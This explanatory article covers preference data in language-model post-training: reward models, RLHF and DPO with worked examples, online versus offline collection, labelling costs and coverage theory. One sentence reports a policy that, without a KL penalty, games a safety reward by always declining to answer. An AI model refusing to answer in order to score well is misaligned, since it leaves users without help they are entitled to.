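# On-policy and off-policy preference data in post-training, and the value of online exploration

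## How preference data train a model, and what on-policy and online mean

Preference data are records of which of two outputs a judge found better. Developers of generative models collect them for post-training, which follows general training on a very large body of text (pre-training) and turns the model into a usable assistant. Large collections of these comparisons already exist, but most cover outputs from other models. Comparisons between a model's own current outputs are called *on-policy* data, while those between outputs from any other source are *off-policy*. On-policy comparisons usually teach a model more, but developers have to collect them afresh. Whether they are worth the expense has been in dispute since 2023, when direct preference optimization (DPO) made it easy to train on a stored set of comparisons without generating new text. Another question is whether developers should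 also practice *exploration*, which means seeking outputs whose labels would be informative even when those outputs do not yet look especially good.

### Policies and preference pairs

A prompt is the text a model receives, and a response is the text it writes back. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.18. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The text so far is the state, the next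 token is the action, and the model is the *policy*, the rule that chooses actions. The *reference policy* is the model before preference training, usually after supervised fine-tuning has taught it to imitate good example responses.

A *preference pair* consists of two responses to one prompt and a label saying which is better. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reproduces one from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In it, a user wants to get their girlfriend to cook more. One response suggests telling her how much the user enjoys her cooking and appreciates the work behind it, and the other vaguely proposes more harmony between the two of them. The labeller chose the first, but the label doesn't record why or how much better the labeller thought it was. Developers use these limited labels because people struggle to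 give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to pick one of two responses, according to *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024).

### From choices to a reward

Learning from choices takes an assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response to a prompt has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a labeller preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

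P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 0.5 chance of being preferred. The higher-reward response has a 0.73 chance if the rewards differ by 1, and a 0.95 chance if they differ by 3. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons can't be used to measure how good a response is in absolute terms. The model also allows for labellers who sometimes pick the worse response, which is realistic, since Xiong and colleagues cite a rate of agreement between people of only about 70%. It can't represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because it gives each response a single reward.

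Developers use this assumption to train a *reward model*. They copy the fine-tuned language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the copy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Training minimizes a loss, which for each pair is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). If the copy gives the winner 1.2 and the loser 0.2, the loss is 0.31; if the scores are reversed, it is 1.31. The finished reward model can score responses that no person has seen, but its scores are less trustworthy the further those responses are from its training data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the typical case, in which a reward model trained on the initial model's mostly low-reward outputs can diverge from human preferences at high rewards.

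Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives response y and π₀(y) is the probability under the reference policy. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) say the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a policy that, without the penalty, maximizes a safety reward by always declining to answer.

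This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response the probability

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy writes two responses equally often and one has a reward higher by 1. With β at 1 the best policy writes the better one 2.7 times as often as the other; with β at 0.1, about 22,000 times as often. Unfortunately Z is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. RLHF approaches the solution by trial instead. In its standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), the current policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises or lowers their probabilities accordingly, over and over.

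### The DPO loss, worked through for one pair

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the sampling. They turned the exact solution around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and the quantity nobody could compute disappears. Put the policy in training, π, in the place of π*, and for a pair in which A won and B lost the loss is

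−log σ( β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) )

Take an invented prompt to which the reference policy gives A with probability 0.20 and B with probability 0.40, and set β to 1. (Real responses are so long that their probabilities are minute, but only the ratios enter the formula.)

| State of the policy | π(A) | π(B) | All other responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, same as the reference | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
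| A has risen, B has fallen | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| A has fallen, B has risen | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| Both have fallen, B by more | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

At the start, both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. The policy writes B twice as often as A, but this doesn't affect the loss because DPO measures change from the reference. In the second state, A's probability has grown by a factor of 1.5 and B's has halved. The difference of the logarithms is log 3, or 1.10, which the logistic function turns into 0.75, so the loss is −log 0.75, or 0.29. Each training step pushes A's probability up and B's down. The size of the push is proportional to the probability that the policy's implied rewards still assign to the wrong order, so a pair that the policy already orders correctly changes it little. That probability is 0.50 at the start, 0.25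 in the second state, and 0.75 in the third.

With a smaller β, the same label can move the policy further from the reference model. When β is 0.1, the probabilities in the second state give A only a 0.53 predicted chance of winning. To raise that chance to 0.75, the ratio for A would have to be about 59,000 times the ratio for B, compared with 3 times when β is 1.

Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF that the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can improve while the preferred response becomes *less* likely. In the example, the loss is 0.29 in both the second and the fourth state, but in the fourth, three quarters of what the policy writes is neither A nor B. This pair carries no information about whether any of those other responses are good. New samples from the policy would consist mostly of them.

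### Three questions behind "online" and "on-policy"

The terms "on-policy" and "online" come from reinforcement learning, and writers on language models use them loosely. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that "online" and "offline" have no agreed definition in this field. Much of the confusion goes away if we ask separately whose responses a preference pair compares, when they were sampled, and who labels them.

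Zhao and colleagues call preference data on-policy when the responses come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from people, other models or earlier versions of the same model.

Offline training uses a fixed dataset collected before training begins, while online training keeps sampling and labelling new responses as the policy changes. This distinction often lines up with the one between off-policy and on-policy data, but the two are different. In the recipe that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the reference policy writes two responses to each prompt and people label them before training starts. The training is offline, but the data are on-policy at the first step. They also say that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets. When the model that produced a dataset is unavailable, they suggest first fine-tuning the starting model on the preferred responses so that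 it at least resembles the source of the data.

Published usage conflicts most over who labels the responses. In ordinary RLHF, people compare responses once, and a reward model learns from their choices. The reward model then stays fixed while it scores new responses from the policy, which no person judges. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, list this procedure as online because the samples come from the current policy. Xiong and colleagues list it as offline because people give no feedback during training. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, call it on-policy and also a kind of offline reinforcement learning. It is less confusing to use "online" to describe the responses and to say separately who labels them.

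| Regime | Whose responses | When sampled | Who labels, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed corpus from other models | Other models or people | Before training | People or an AI judge, before training |
| Fixed corpus from the starting policy | The reference policy | Once, before training | People or an AI judge, before training |
| New samples, old labels | The current policy | Throughout training | A fixed reward model, fitted to earlier comparisons |
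| New samples and new labels, in rounds | The latest version of the policy | Once per round | People or an AI judge, in every round |
| New samples and new labels, continuously | The current policy | At every update, or nearly | In practice an AI judge, on the spot |

The first two regimes are offline and the other three are online. DPO can run in all of them except the strict form of the third, where PPO is the standard choice. A developer can still adapt the third regime to DPO by using the reward model to pick the better of two new samples and then training on that pair.

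Training in rounds lets people keep comparing responses as the policy changes. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, describes a cycle in which the team mixed new comparisons of the latest policy's responses with the existing ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, and trained new policies against those reward models. The paper notes that its use of "online" is unconventional, because each round trained a new model instead of continuing to train the old one. According to Xiong and colleagues, Anthropic and Meta's Llama 2 team ran such rounds roughly weekly.

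Ideally, people would label responses continuously, but *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) considers it usually infeasible to have a human judge every response. An AI judge can label responses throughout training instead. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, 2024), the current policy generates two responses at each training iteration, and a separate language model picks the better one. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) sets out, the DPO loss is the same as above; only the source of the pairs changes.

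Some systems fit more than one row. Dong and colleagues train in rounds, as in the fourth row, but their labels belong to the third row because they come from a model trained on public comparison datasets. They used this model because they could not afford human labels.

New samples labelled by the reward model contain no human judgement beyond the old comparisons, so it is not obvious why they should help. Xiong and colleagues conjecture that judging a response is simpler than writing one, so a reward model generalizes further than a policy from the same number of comparisons. The policy would then improve by learning from the reward model's labels on responses that were not in the original pairs.

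Their experiment gives a rough idea of how much new responses and new labels each contribute. They trained policies with 3 billion parameters and used a larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, in place of human annotators, both to supply the "true" labels and to score the finished policies. DPO on 77,000 stored pairs reached an average score of 2.15. A method that repeatedly sampled new responses and labelled them with a reward model fitted to the stored pairs reached 2.59. Training in three rounds on 25,000 stored pairs plus 52,000 newly labelled ones reached 2.67. Most of the improvement over DPO therefore required no new labels from UltraRM-13B. However, the methods differ in more than their data, and the experiment used one small model and a labeller far more consistent than people, so the proportions may well not carry over to other settings.

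### On-policy data do not stay on-policy

A set of responses is on-policy relative to a policy at a particular moment. Every training step changes the policy but not the responses. Guo points out that even if the policy had written every response in a stored dataset, training on them would become off-policy as the model evolved. In the invented example above, responses other than A and B made up 40% of the reference policy's output and 75% of the policy's output in the last state. A dataset sampled at the start would still have about 40%.

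In real training the gap can be enormous. Dong and colleagues cite Anthropic's RLHF runs, in which the ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and under the starting policy averaged more than e^25 (about 70 billion). The starting policy would almost never have written such responses, and they conclude that a dataset collected in advance is unlikely to be enough for finding the best policy.

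How quickly data become off-policy depends on the training method. Tajwar and colleagues contrast PPO with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm. REINFORCE uses each sampled response for one update and then discards it, while PPO uses it for several and filters out responses whose probability has shifted too far since the policy generated them. Training in rounds uses much older data, because the policy changes throughout a round before anyone samples new responses. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) accepts this because updating a large model takes a lot of compute, so it collects a very large batch per round instead of updating after each pair. No fixed threshold separates on-policy from off-policy data, but in practice people count responses as on-policy if the current version of the policy, or a very recent one, generated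 them.

With unlimited data and computation, the difference would vanish. Tajwar and colleagues observe that the various training methods all have the same optimal policy in theory. Calandriello and colleagues prove a related result for DPO. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the exact solution of the RLHF objective is a stationary point of both online and offline DPO. In practice, the regimes differ because data are finite and, above all, because of *coverage*, which is how well the source of the data includes the responses that a good policy would give.

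Sampling from the current policy improves coverage only if it happens to produce new kinds of responses. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) calls the standard online loop passive because it relies only on the randomness of the policy's output to explore. A good response that the policy almost never generates will therefore almost never be labeled.

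## How offline and online preference data are collected, and what each costs

Online training needs a running model, a steady supply of new labels and repeated rounds of training, whereas offline training needs only an existing set of comparisons. Whether online training is worth the extra expense depends heavily on who labels the responses, since a specialist's judgement can cost a thousand times as much as an AI model's.

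### Why large stores of comparisons exist

The two responses in a preference pair are fixed text, so a developer can train on a labeled pair years later without running the models that wrote the responses or hiring anyone to label them again. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes large offline datasets as cheap and easy to obtain, and online collection as requiring frequent human feedback and constant updating and deployment of a large model.

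Fixed data also make experiments repeatable. If two teams train with different loss functions on the same stored pairs, a difference in their results can't come from the pairs. Two online runs may differ because of their data as well, since each policy generates the responses it is trained on.

The same labels can be reused in a series of datasets. In 2024, the AI company Skywork built a preference dataset by combining existing collections, including NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*). Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, then used that dataset as the seed for a much larger one. The drawback is that many models learn from nearly the same labels. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 best reward models on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, shared a base model or had very similar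 training data.

Many preference labels never become public. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that contracts with labelling companies often prohibit the buyer from releasing the results, and that AI companies regard their human data as a competitive advantage. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. Public datasets therefore probably contain only a small part of the preference data that developers have paid for.

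### How representative corpora were made

Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains about 170,000 comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, according to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024). The responses came from a few models that Wang and colleagues call weak by the standards of 2025, and crowdworkers labelled them under limited quality control. Many people now use HH-RLHF as an offline corpus, but Anthropic collected part of its helpfulness data online. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the helpfulness data into comparisons from early models, from models that generated several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, and from policies in the online rounds. Anyone who downloads the last group today is using off-policy data, although it was on-policy for Anthropic in 2022.

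UltraFeedback, released in October 2023, used GPT-4 instead of crowdworkers to rate the responses to each prompt. Developers then paired the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Lambert credits this dataset with starting the boom in DPO. Its labels were more reliable than those of loosely supervised crowdworkers, but they reflected GPT-4's errors and biases. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 picks the better response in only 86% of RewardBench's pairs and tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. OpenAI's terms of use can also restrict commercial use of the labels.

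Similar data exists for image generation. Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset from 2023, records choices that users of a web application made between images generated from their own prompts. Commercial services such as Midjourney, which shows several images per prompt, collect such choices from customers. Lambert says such companies use the selections to fine-tune their models.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, released in March 2025, returned to human labellers. It has 40,476 samples, of which 46% are general requests and the rest cover science, programming and 13 languages other than English. The prompts came from public collections of conversations with chatbots, and two different models from a pool of 17 responded to each. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions labelled the data. Those judging science questions needed a relevant degree, and those judging programming questions needed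 work experience in software. Three to five people judged each pair of responses, giving at least 120,000 judgements in total. They used a six-point scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better, and explained each choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not ask a language model.

Wang and colleagues then filtered these judgements, dropping any sample where anyone had marked both responses as invalid. For each remaining sample, they kept the three scores closest to each other, discarded the sample if those differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them. With scores of 2, 2, 1 and −3, they would drop the −3 and average the rest to 1.67, which rounds to 2. With scores of 3, 1 and −1, they would discard the sample. The reported agreement between labellers is high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), partly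 because the filtering removes disagreements.

The 17 models were popular when labelling began in August 2024, so the comparisons were about seven months out of date when they became available outside NVIDIA.

The largest public collection of 2025, SynPref-40M, contains hardly any new responses. Liu and colleagues pooled 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources and checked their labels in two stages. In the first, people verified a small set of pairs using search engines and other tools, while language models labelled a larger set. The team trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-verified ones. They then fetched similar pairs from the pool to label next, taking more where the reward model was wrong or unsure. They took eight for a wrong prediction, four for a correct one made with probability 0.6, and one for a correct one made with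 probability 0.9. The language models saw similar human-labelled examples before judging each new pair. Eight iterations produced about a million pairs.

The second stage involved no people. If a pair's original label matched the reward model's preference, the pair was kept without further labelling; otherwise, language models made the decision. Another reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, filtered the data further, leaving about 26 million pairs.

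In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs failed to produce a better reward model than the seed data alone, while adding checked pairs kept improving it. Many of the discarded pairs seem to have been mislabeled. When Liu and colleagues swapped winner and loser in the discarded pairs and added them back, their 8-billion-parameter reward model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. However, they did not verify the swapped labels, and a reward model's benchmark scores don't measure how good a policy trained on it would be. Still, the result suggests that an old corpus takes further work to use well, even if it is free to download.

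### One round of online collection

To start an online round, the developer chooses prompts and the current policy writes two or more responses to each. If labellers converse with the model, it has to be running while they work, because the conversation usually continues from the response they choose. Anthropic deployed several versions of its policy at once, from different points in training and different rounds, which gave labellers more varied responses than one version would have.

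The pairs then go to labellers with written instructions. Most developers hire a specialist company to do the labelling. According to Lambert, a typical contract runs for about six weeks, with a batch of labels delivered each week, and a smaller contract costs around $500,000. At $1 to $10 a label, that would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 comparisons. Developers use the first batches mostly to calibrate the instructions, and expect to throw out a larger share of them than of later batches.

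Checking each batch of labels raises the cost of each usable comparison. In HelpSteer3, for example, several people judge the same pair, and the developer discards pairs on which they disagree too much. If labels cost $1 each and a quarter fail the check, each usable comparison costs $1.33.

The developer then retrains the reward model and the policy, or just the policy if using DPO. If tests show that the new policy is better than the old one, the developer uses it to generate the responses for the next batch.

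All of this has to fit within the labelling company's weekly schedule. Lambert says teams hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. A team whose training or evaluation tools aren't ready must keep paying for comparisons of responses from a model it has lost confidence in, and the unused data go stale. Lambert estimates that developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never contributed to a final model.

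*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a small test of this cycle. The researchers started with an instruction-following agent trained to imitate human behaviour, and collected 55,000 episodes in which people asked it to build various towers. They labelled the episodes, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train a new agent. They then collected feedback on the new agent, added it to the earlier data, and trained the reward model and agent again. They called this two-round test a proof of concept and left open how best to alternate between training and collection.

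Meta's rounds for Llama 2 were far larger. *Llama 2* (2023) describes 14 weekly batches containing over a million comparisons in total. Later batches tended to be bigger because Meta added labellers and the existing ones became faster with practice. But the comparisons also became harder as the policy improved, and labellers marked a sharply growing share of pairs as nearly equal or unsure.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose reward is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time, so a single label for such a pair is close to random. In late rounds, a developer may therefore need several labels per pair to be as confident as they were with one in early rounds, which raises the cost of a reliable answer even though the price per label stays the same.

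Anthropic's online rounds seem to have produced better responses to compare. Its final reward model, trained on all the data, scored responses from these rounds higher than those from the earlier stages of collection. This isn't an independent test, because Anthropic had trained the policies in those rounds to score well on closely related reward models.

More recent open models mostly avoid repeated human rounds. Lambert lists Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, from the research institute Ai2, among models whose developers used DPO. NVIDIA's Nemotron models instead used online training with both human comparisons and feedback from language models. A developer with a reward model trained on the HelpSteer comparisons can keep scoring new samples from the policy while paying for human labels only once. The largest companies have not disclosed how they combine human and AI labels for their latest models.

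### The price of a label

In 2026, a human comparison costs at least about $1 and sometimes more than $10, according to Lambert, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than one cent, a ratio of at least 100 to 1. The gap was smaller in 2023. For comparing summaries of online posts, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a human label would cost $0.67, based on reading 304 words at Google Cloud's rate of 11 cents per 50 words, and a GPT-4 label $0.06, a ratio of about 11 to 1.

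The estimates aren't fully comparable, because the 2023 one leaves out the cost of training labellers, hiring experts and setting up the AI judge. Ordinary crowdwork can be much cheaper than Lambert's range. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), researchers paid crowdworkers $18 an hour and obtained 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 ratings of single responses for $1,000, or about 17 cents per judgement. Four people judged each item, so a comparison with all four judgements cost several times that.

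*HRLAIF* (2024) reports that human labelling in China cost ¥6.3 per pair, with three people judging each pair. GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, judged nine responses to a prompt, enough to form 36 pairs, for ¥0.32. Its labels on mathematics problems were nearly worthless, since only 55.55% were right. Breaking the judgement into several steps raised accuracy to 80% and the price to ¥0.35 per prompt, and the gain in accuracy mattered far more than any saving on the label price could have.

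Putting more effort into each human label can also improve a reward model. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of having people check labels for the same reward model, which started at an average benchmark score of 71.0. When labellers saw only the conversation and the two responses, the score rose to 71.4. It rose to 72.1 when they also had a description of the task and guidelines for judging that particular pair, and to 74.2 with the full procedure, which added search engines and other tools. The quick human check therefore added 0.4 points, little more than the 0.1 points gained in a related experiment by having language models filter the pairs.

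Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. Noise averages out when more people judge the same pair, which is why NVIDIA paid for three to five judgements of each. Repeated judgements don't remove bias, because an AI judge that favors its own style of writing will favor it every time it is asked.

Mixing human and AI labels can keep much of the saving. In *RLTHF* (2025), GPT-4o labelled all the pairs, and people relabelled a carefully chosen 6% of those from HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on part of the result then labelled the whole dataset. A policy trained on these labels did better than policies trained only on human labels or only on AI labels, which won 55.7% and 49.2% of comparisons with the starting model, respectively. For 100,000 pairs at $1 per human label and one cent per AI label, human labels alone would cost $100,000 and the mixture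 about $7,000. It is surprising that the mixture beat purely human labels, since its human labels came from the same dataset. The reward model may have corrected some of the errors in individual labels. However, another AI model judged the responses, so the result may partly reflect what AI judges prefer.

### Waiting time and the cost of generation

Human labels also take time, and a developer can't always buy them when they would be most useful. Lambert reports that labelling companies plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and that buyers must book mathematicians and programmers weeks in advance. A team that waits for a better policy before collecting comparisons may find that the labellers are no longer available. Once work begins, labels arrive weekly, which limits how often the policy can be trained on new human judgements. An AI judge avoids these delays, so it is faster as well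 as cheaper.

Online training also has to generate the responses. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) lists the compute needed for generation as a main drawback of online methods, along with instability when the policy writes poor responses. A developer who reuses an existing offline dataset avoids this computation because someone else has already generated the responses. A developer who collects a new offline dataset generates them once.

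*Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how to reduce the computation that online DPO needs. Online DPO normally generates and scores responses for every prompt in a large pool. Some earlier methods train only on the most useful pairs, but they generate all of them first. Zhang and colleagues instead group similar prompts, generate pairs for a few prompts from each group, and use these pairs to decide where to generate more. They report that this took a third of the computation of using every prompt, and half that of the best existing selection methods, with no loss of quality compared with the full set.

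These ratios allow an estimate of how much computation goes to generation, including scoring by the reward model. Suppose using every prompt takes 3 units of computation, selecting after generation takes 2, and selecting beforehand takes 1. Selecting after generation still requires generating all the responses, so generation takes at most 2 of the original 3 units. Selecting beforehand saves one more unit, which must come mostly from generation if the two approaches train on similar numbers of pairs and use about the same computation for selection. Generation would then take between one third and two thirds of the total computation. The reported ratios are rounded and come from models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the estimate is rough.

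Olmo 3, a model with 32 billion parameters, gives a rough sense of how much computation sampling during training can add at a larger scale. Lambert recounts that trying a full range of learning rates with DPO took about 18 hours, using 64 GPUs per run. Reinforcement learning first took about five days, and Ai2 later continued it for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. That extension used about 113,000 GPU-hours, compared with at most about 1,150 for a single DPO run. Generating responses does not explain all of this hundredfold difference. The reinforcement learning rewarded verifiably correct answers instead of preferred ones, its responses contained long chains of reasoning, and Ai2 kept training because the model kept improving. The DPO figure also excludes the work of producing the pairs.

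### When fewer but dearer labels win

These costs fit into one formula:

total cost = labels × (label price + responses sampled per label × generation price) + rounds × fixed cost per round

The label price should be the price per usable label, meaning one that passes the checks. The number of responses sampled per label is two if the policy generates only the pair that the labeller sees, and higher if the developer generates several responses and selects two. The fixed cost covers the expenses of a round that don't depend on the number of labels, such as retraining, evaluation, deployment and managing the labellers.

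In this example, which uses invented prices, a developer can reach the same quality with either an offline or an online plan. The offline plan collects 100,000 new labels in one round, with two responses per label. The online plan takes five rounds and samples eight responses per label to choose a good pair. Human labellers cost 50% more under the online plan because they must be available at short notice. Each response costs $0.002 to generate, and each round has a fixed cost of $20,000 with human labellers or $1,000 with an AI judge.

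With crowdworkers at $1 per label, the offline plan costs 100,000 × ($1 + 2 × $0.002) + $20,000, or $120,400. The online plan has fixed costs of $100,000, and each label costs $1.50 + 8 × $0.002, or $1.516. The online plan is therefore cheaper only if it needs fewer than about 13,500 labels, which is ($120,400 − $100,000) / $1.516.

| Labeller (all prices invented) | Label price, offline | Label price, online | Offline total | Fixed cost, five online rounds | Online plan is cheaper below |
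|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker | $1 | $1.50 | $120,400 | $100,000 | 13,500 labels |
| Specialist | $10 | $15 | $1,020,400 | $100,000 | 61,300 labels |
| AI judge | $0.01 | $0.01 | $2,400 | $5,000 | Never |

If the online plan needed a tenth as many labels, as in the reported result where 20,000 online labels matched 200,000 offline ones, it would need 10,000. It would cost $115,160 with crowdworkers, only about 4% less than the offline plan, and about $250,000 with specialists, three quarters less. The case for collecting fewer labels on better-chosen responses is therefore stronger when each label costs more.

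The number of rounds matters almost as much as the label price. With crowdworkers and two rounds instead of five, the break-even point rises from 13,500 labels to about 53,000. But with fewer rounds, the policy moves further from its data before new samples arrive, which may reduce the saving in labels that the online plan depends on. A big programme can afford more rounds because it spreads their cost over more labels. At the invented price of $20,000 each, Llama 2's 14 rounds would have cost $280,000, or less than 28 cents for each of its more than one million comparisons.

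With an AI judge, labels cost so little that using fewer of them hardly matters. In the example, the eight responses cost 1.6 cents and the label one cent, so generating fewer responses would save more than asking for fewer judgements. The total is small under either plan, so a developer who uses an AI judge online would normally do so to get a better policy rather than to save money.

The offline plan is also likely to be cheaper when a suitable corpus already exists, because its responses and labels cost the new user nothing apart from any checking, while an online plan pays for new ones in several rounds. The example also assumes that the offline plan can reach the same quality with enough labels. If the stored responses include nothing like what a good policy would write, another 100,000 labels on them may not help, and the online plan can be worth paying for even when it costs more.

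## Why coverage decides how much a comparison teaches

Suppose the best response to a prompt has a probability of 1/1000 under the model that generates the data. A pair of independent samples includes it with probability 1 − 0.999², or about 0.2%, so a developer has to label about 50,000 pairs to get 100 that include it. If an update raises the response's probability to 1/20, about 10% of pairs include it, and labeling about 1,000 pairs is enough.

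Coverage puts a number on this difference. Let π be a target policy, such as the one the developer hopes to reach, and let μ be the distribution that produced the data. The coverage coefficient is

C = the largest value of π(y)/μ(y) over all responses y

A large coverage coefficient C means poor coverage. Its lowest possible value is 1, when the two distributions are identical. If the target produces the best response half the time and no other response has a higher ratio, C is 500 before the update and 10 after it.

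### How poor coverage magnifies errors

Training keeps a model's average error low on the data, but the developer cares about errors on the responses that the trained policy will write. Coverage limits how far apart the two can be:

average squared error on the target's responses ≤ C × average squared error on the data

This holds because moving from the data to the target changes each response's weight in the average from μ(y) to π(y), and no weight grows by more than a factor of C. Suppose a reward model is exactly right about every response except one, which makes up 0.1% of the data and has a squared error of 10. The average squared error on the data is 0.01. If the target policy writes that response 10% of the time, the average on its responses is 1, a hundred times higher. Testing the reward model on more pairs from the same source would probably not reveal the error, because the response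 is just as rare there.

Very poor coverage can prevent learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that first made a chosen quotation more or less likely under several models, then trained them with a reward for producing it. The models that had almost no initial chance of producing the quotation, including an unmodified Qwen3-8B Base, never learned to do so. The reward was sparse, so a near miss gave no learning signal. Preference labels can favour the closer of two failed attempts, so preference training may work from a lower initial probability.

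*The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses "coverage" for a related quantity, the probability that a pre-trained model gives to high-quality responses. It presents this probability as necessary and sufficient for post-training to succeed, and argues that ordinary next-token prediction tends to improve it.

### Which policies the data must cover

The coefficient depends on the target, but nobody knows the best policy before training. A guarantee therefore has to say which possible targets the data must cover. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare two conditions, taking the reference policy π₀ as the source of the data:

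- **Global coverage:** π(y)/π₀(y) is at most some constant C_global for every response, every prompt and *every* policy π.
- **Local KL-ball coverage:** the ratio is at most some constant C_local for every response and prompt, but only for policies whose average KL divergence from the reference is below a chosen limit.

Global coverage is a strong condition because it must hold for every policy, including one that always writes the reference policy's least likely response. C_global is therefore at least as large as the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 ten-token responses.

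The local condition applies only to policies within a set KL divergence of the reference, but that limit doesn't guarantee a small coefficient. A policy can give one response a probability of 0.1, 22,000 times its probability under the reference, and still have a KL divergence below 1. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that C_local is reasonably small.

Their main result is that offline contrastive methods such as DPO need global coverage, while local coverage is enough for online reinforcement learning. Both guarantees have the same form. Let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. The trained policy's shortfall on the RLHF objective (reward minus the KL penalty) is then at most of the order

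C_global × √ε for DPO, and C_local × √ε for online reinforcement learning

DPO learns an implicit reward, β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The KL ball contains only some of the policies, so C_local can't exceed C_global. The online guarantee is therefore never worse than the offline one, and it can be far better.

"Online" here refers to the regime with new samples and old labels, so the theorem says nothing about the value of new labels.

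### How DPO can fail outside its data

The proof that DPO needs global coverage uses a single prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy generates only A and B, so no stored pair contains C. In the version below, with invented numbers, A and B have equal rewards and the reference policy generates each half the time. The best policy under the RLHF objective is then the reference policy.

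Suppose DPO learns implicit rewards for A and B that are both too low by 0.1. The probabilities of A and B are then each e^(−0.1/β) times what they should be, and the missing probability goes to the third response.

| Response | Reference and best policy | DPO policy, β = 1 | DPO policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Third response, absent from the data | 0 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

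All three policies have the same DPO loss because the log-ratios of A and B are equal in each one. More labels on A and B would not help distinguish the policies. Song and colleagues assume that DPO's implicit rewards are nearly right in absolute terms, which is a stronger guarantee than the loss can provide, since it only constrains rewards relative to each other. Even then, a small error can still give some probability to a response that the reference policy never writes, which makes both the KL divergence and the shortfall on the objective infinite.

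This failure is surprising because Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same objective as RLHF. According to Song and colleagues, the two are equivalent only if the implicit reward is right for every response, but fitting a finite set of pairs can only make the reward accurate on average over responses like those in the data.

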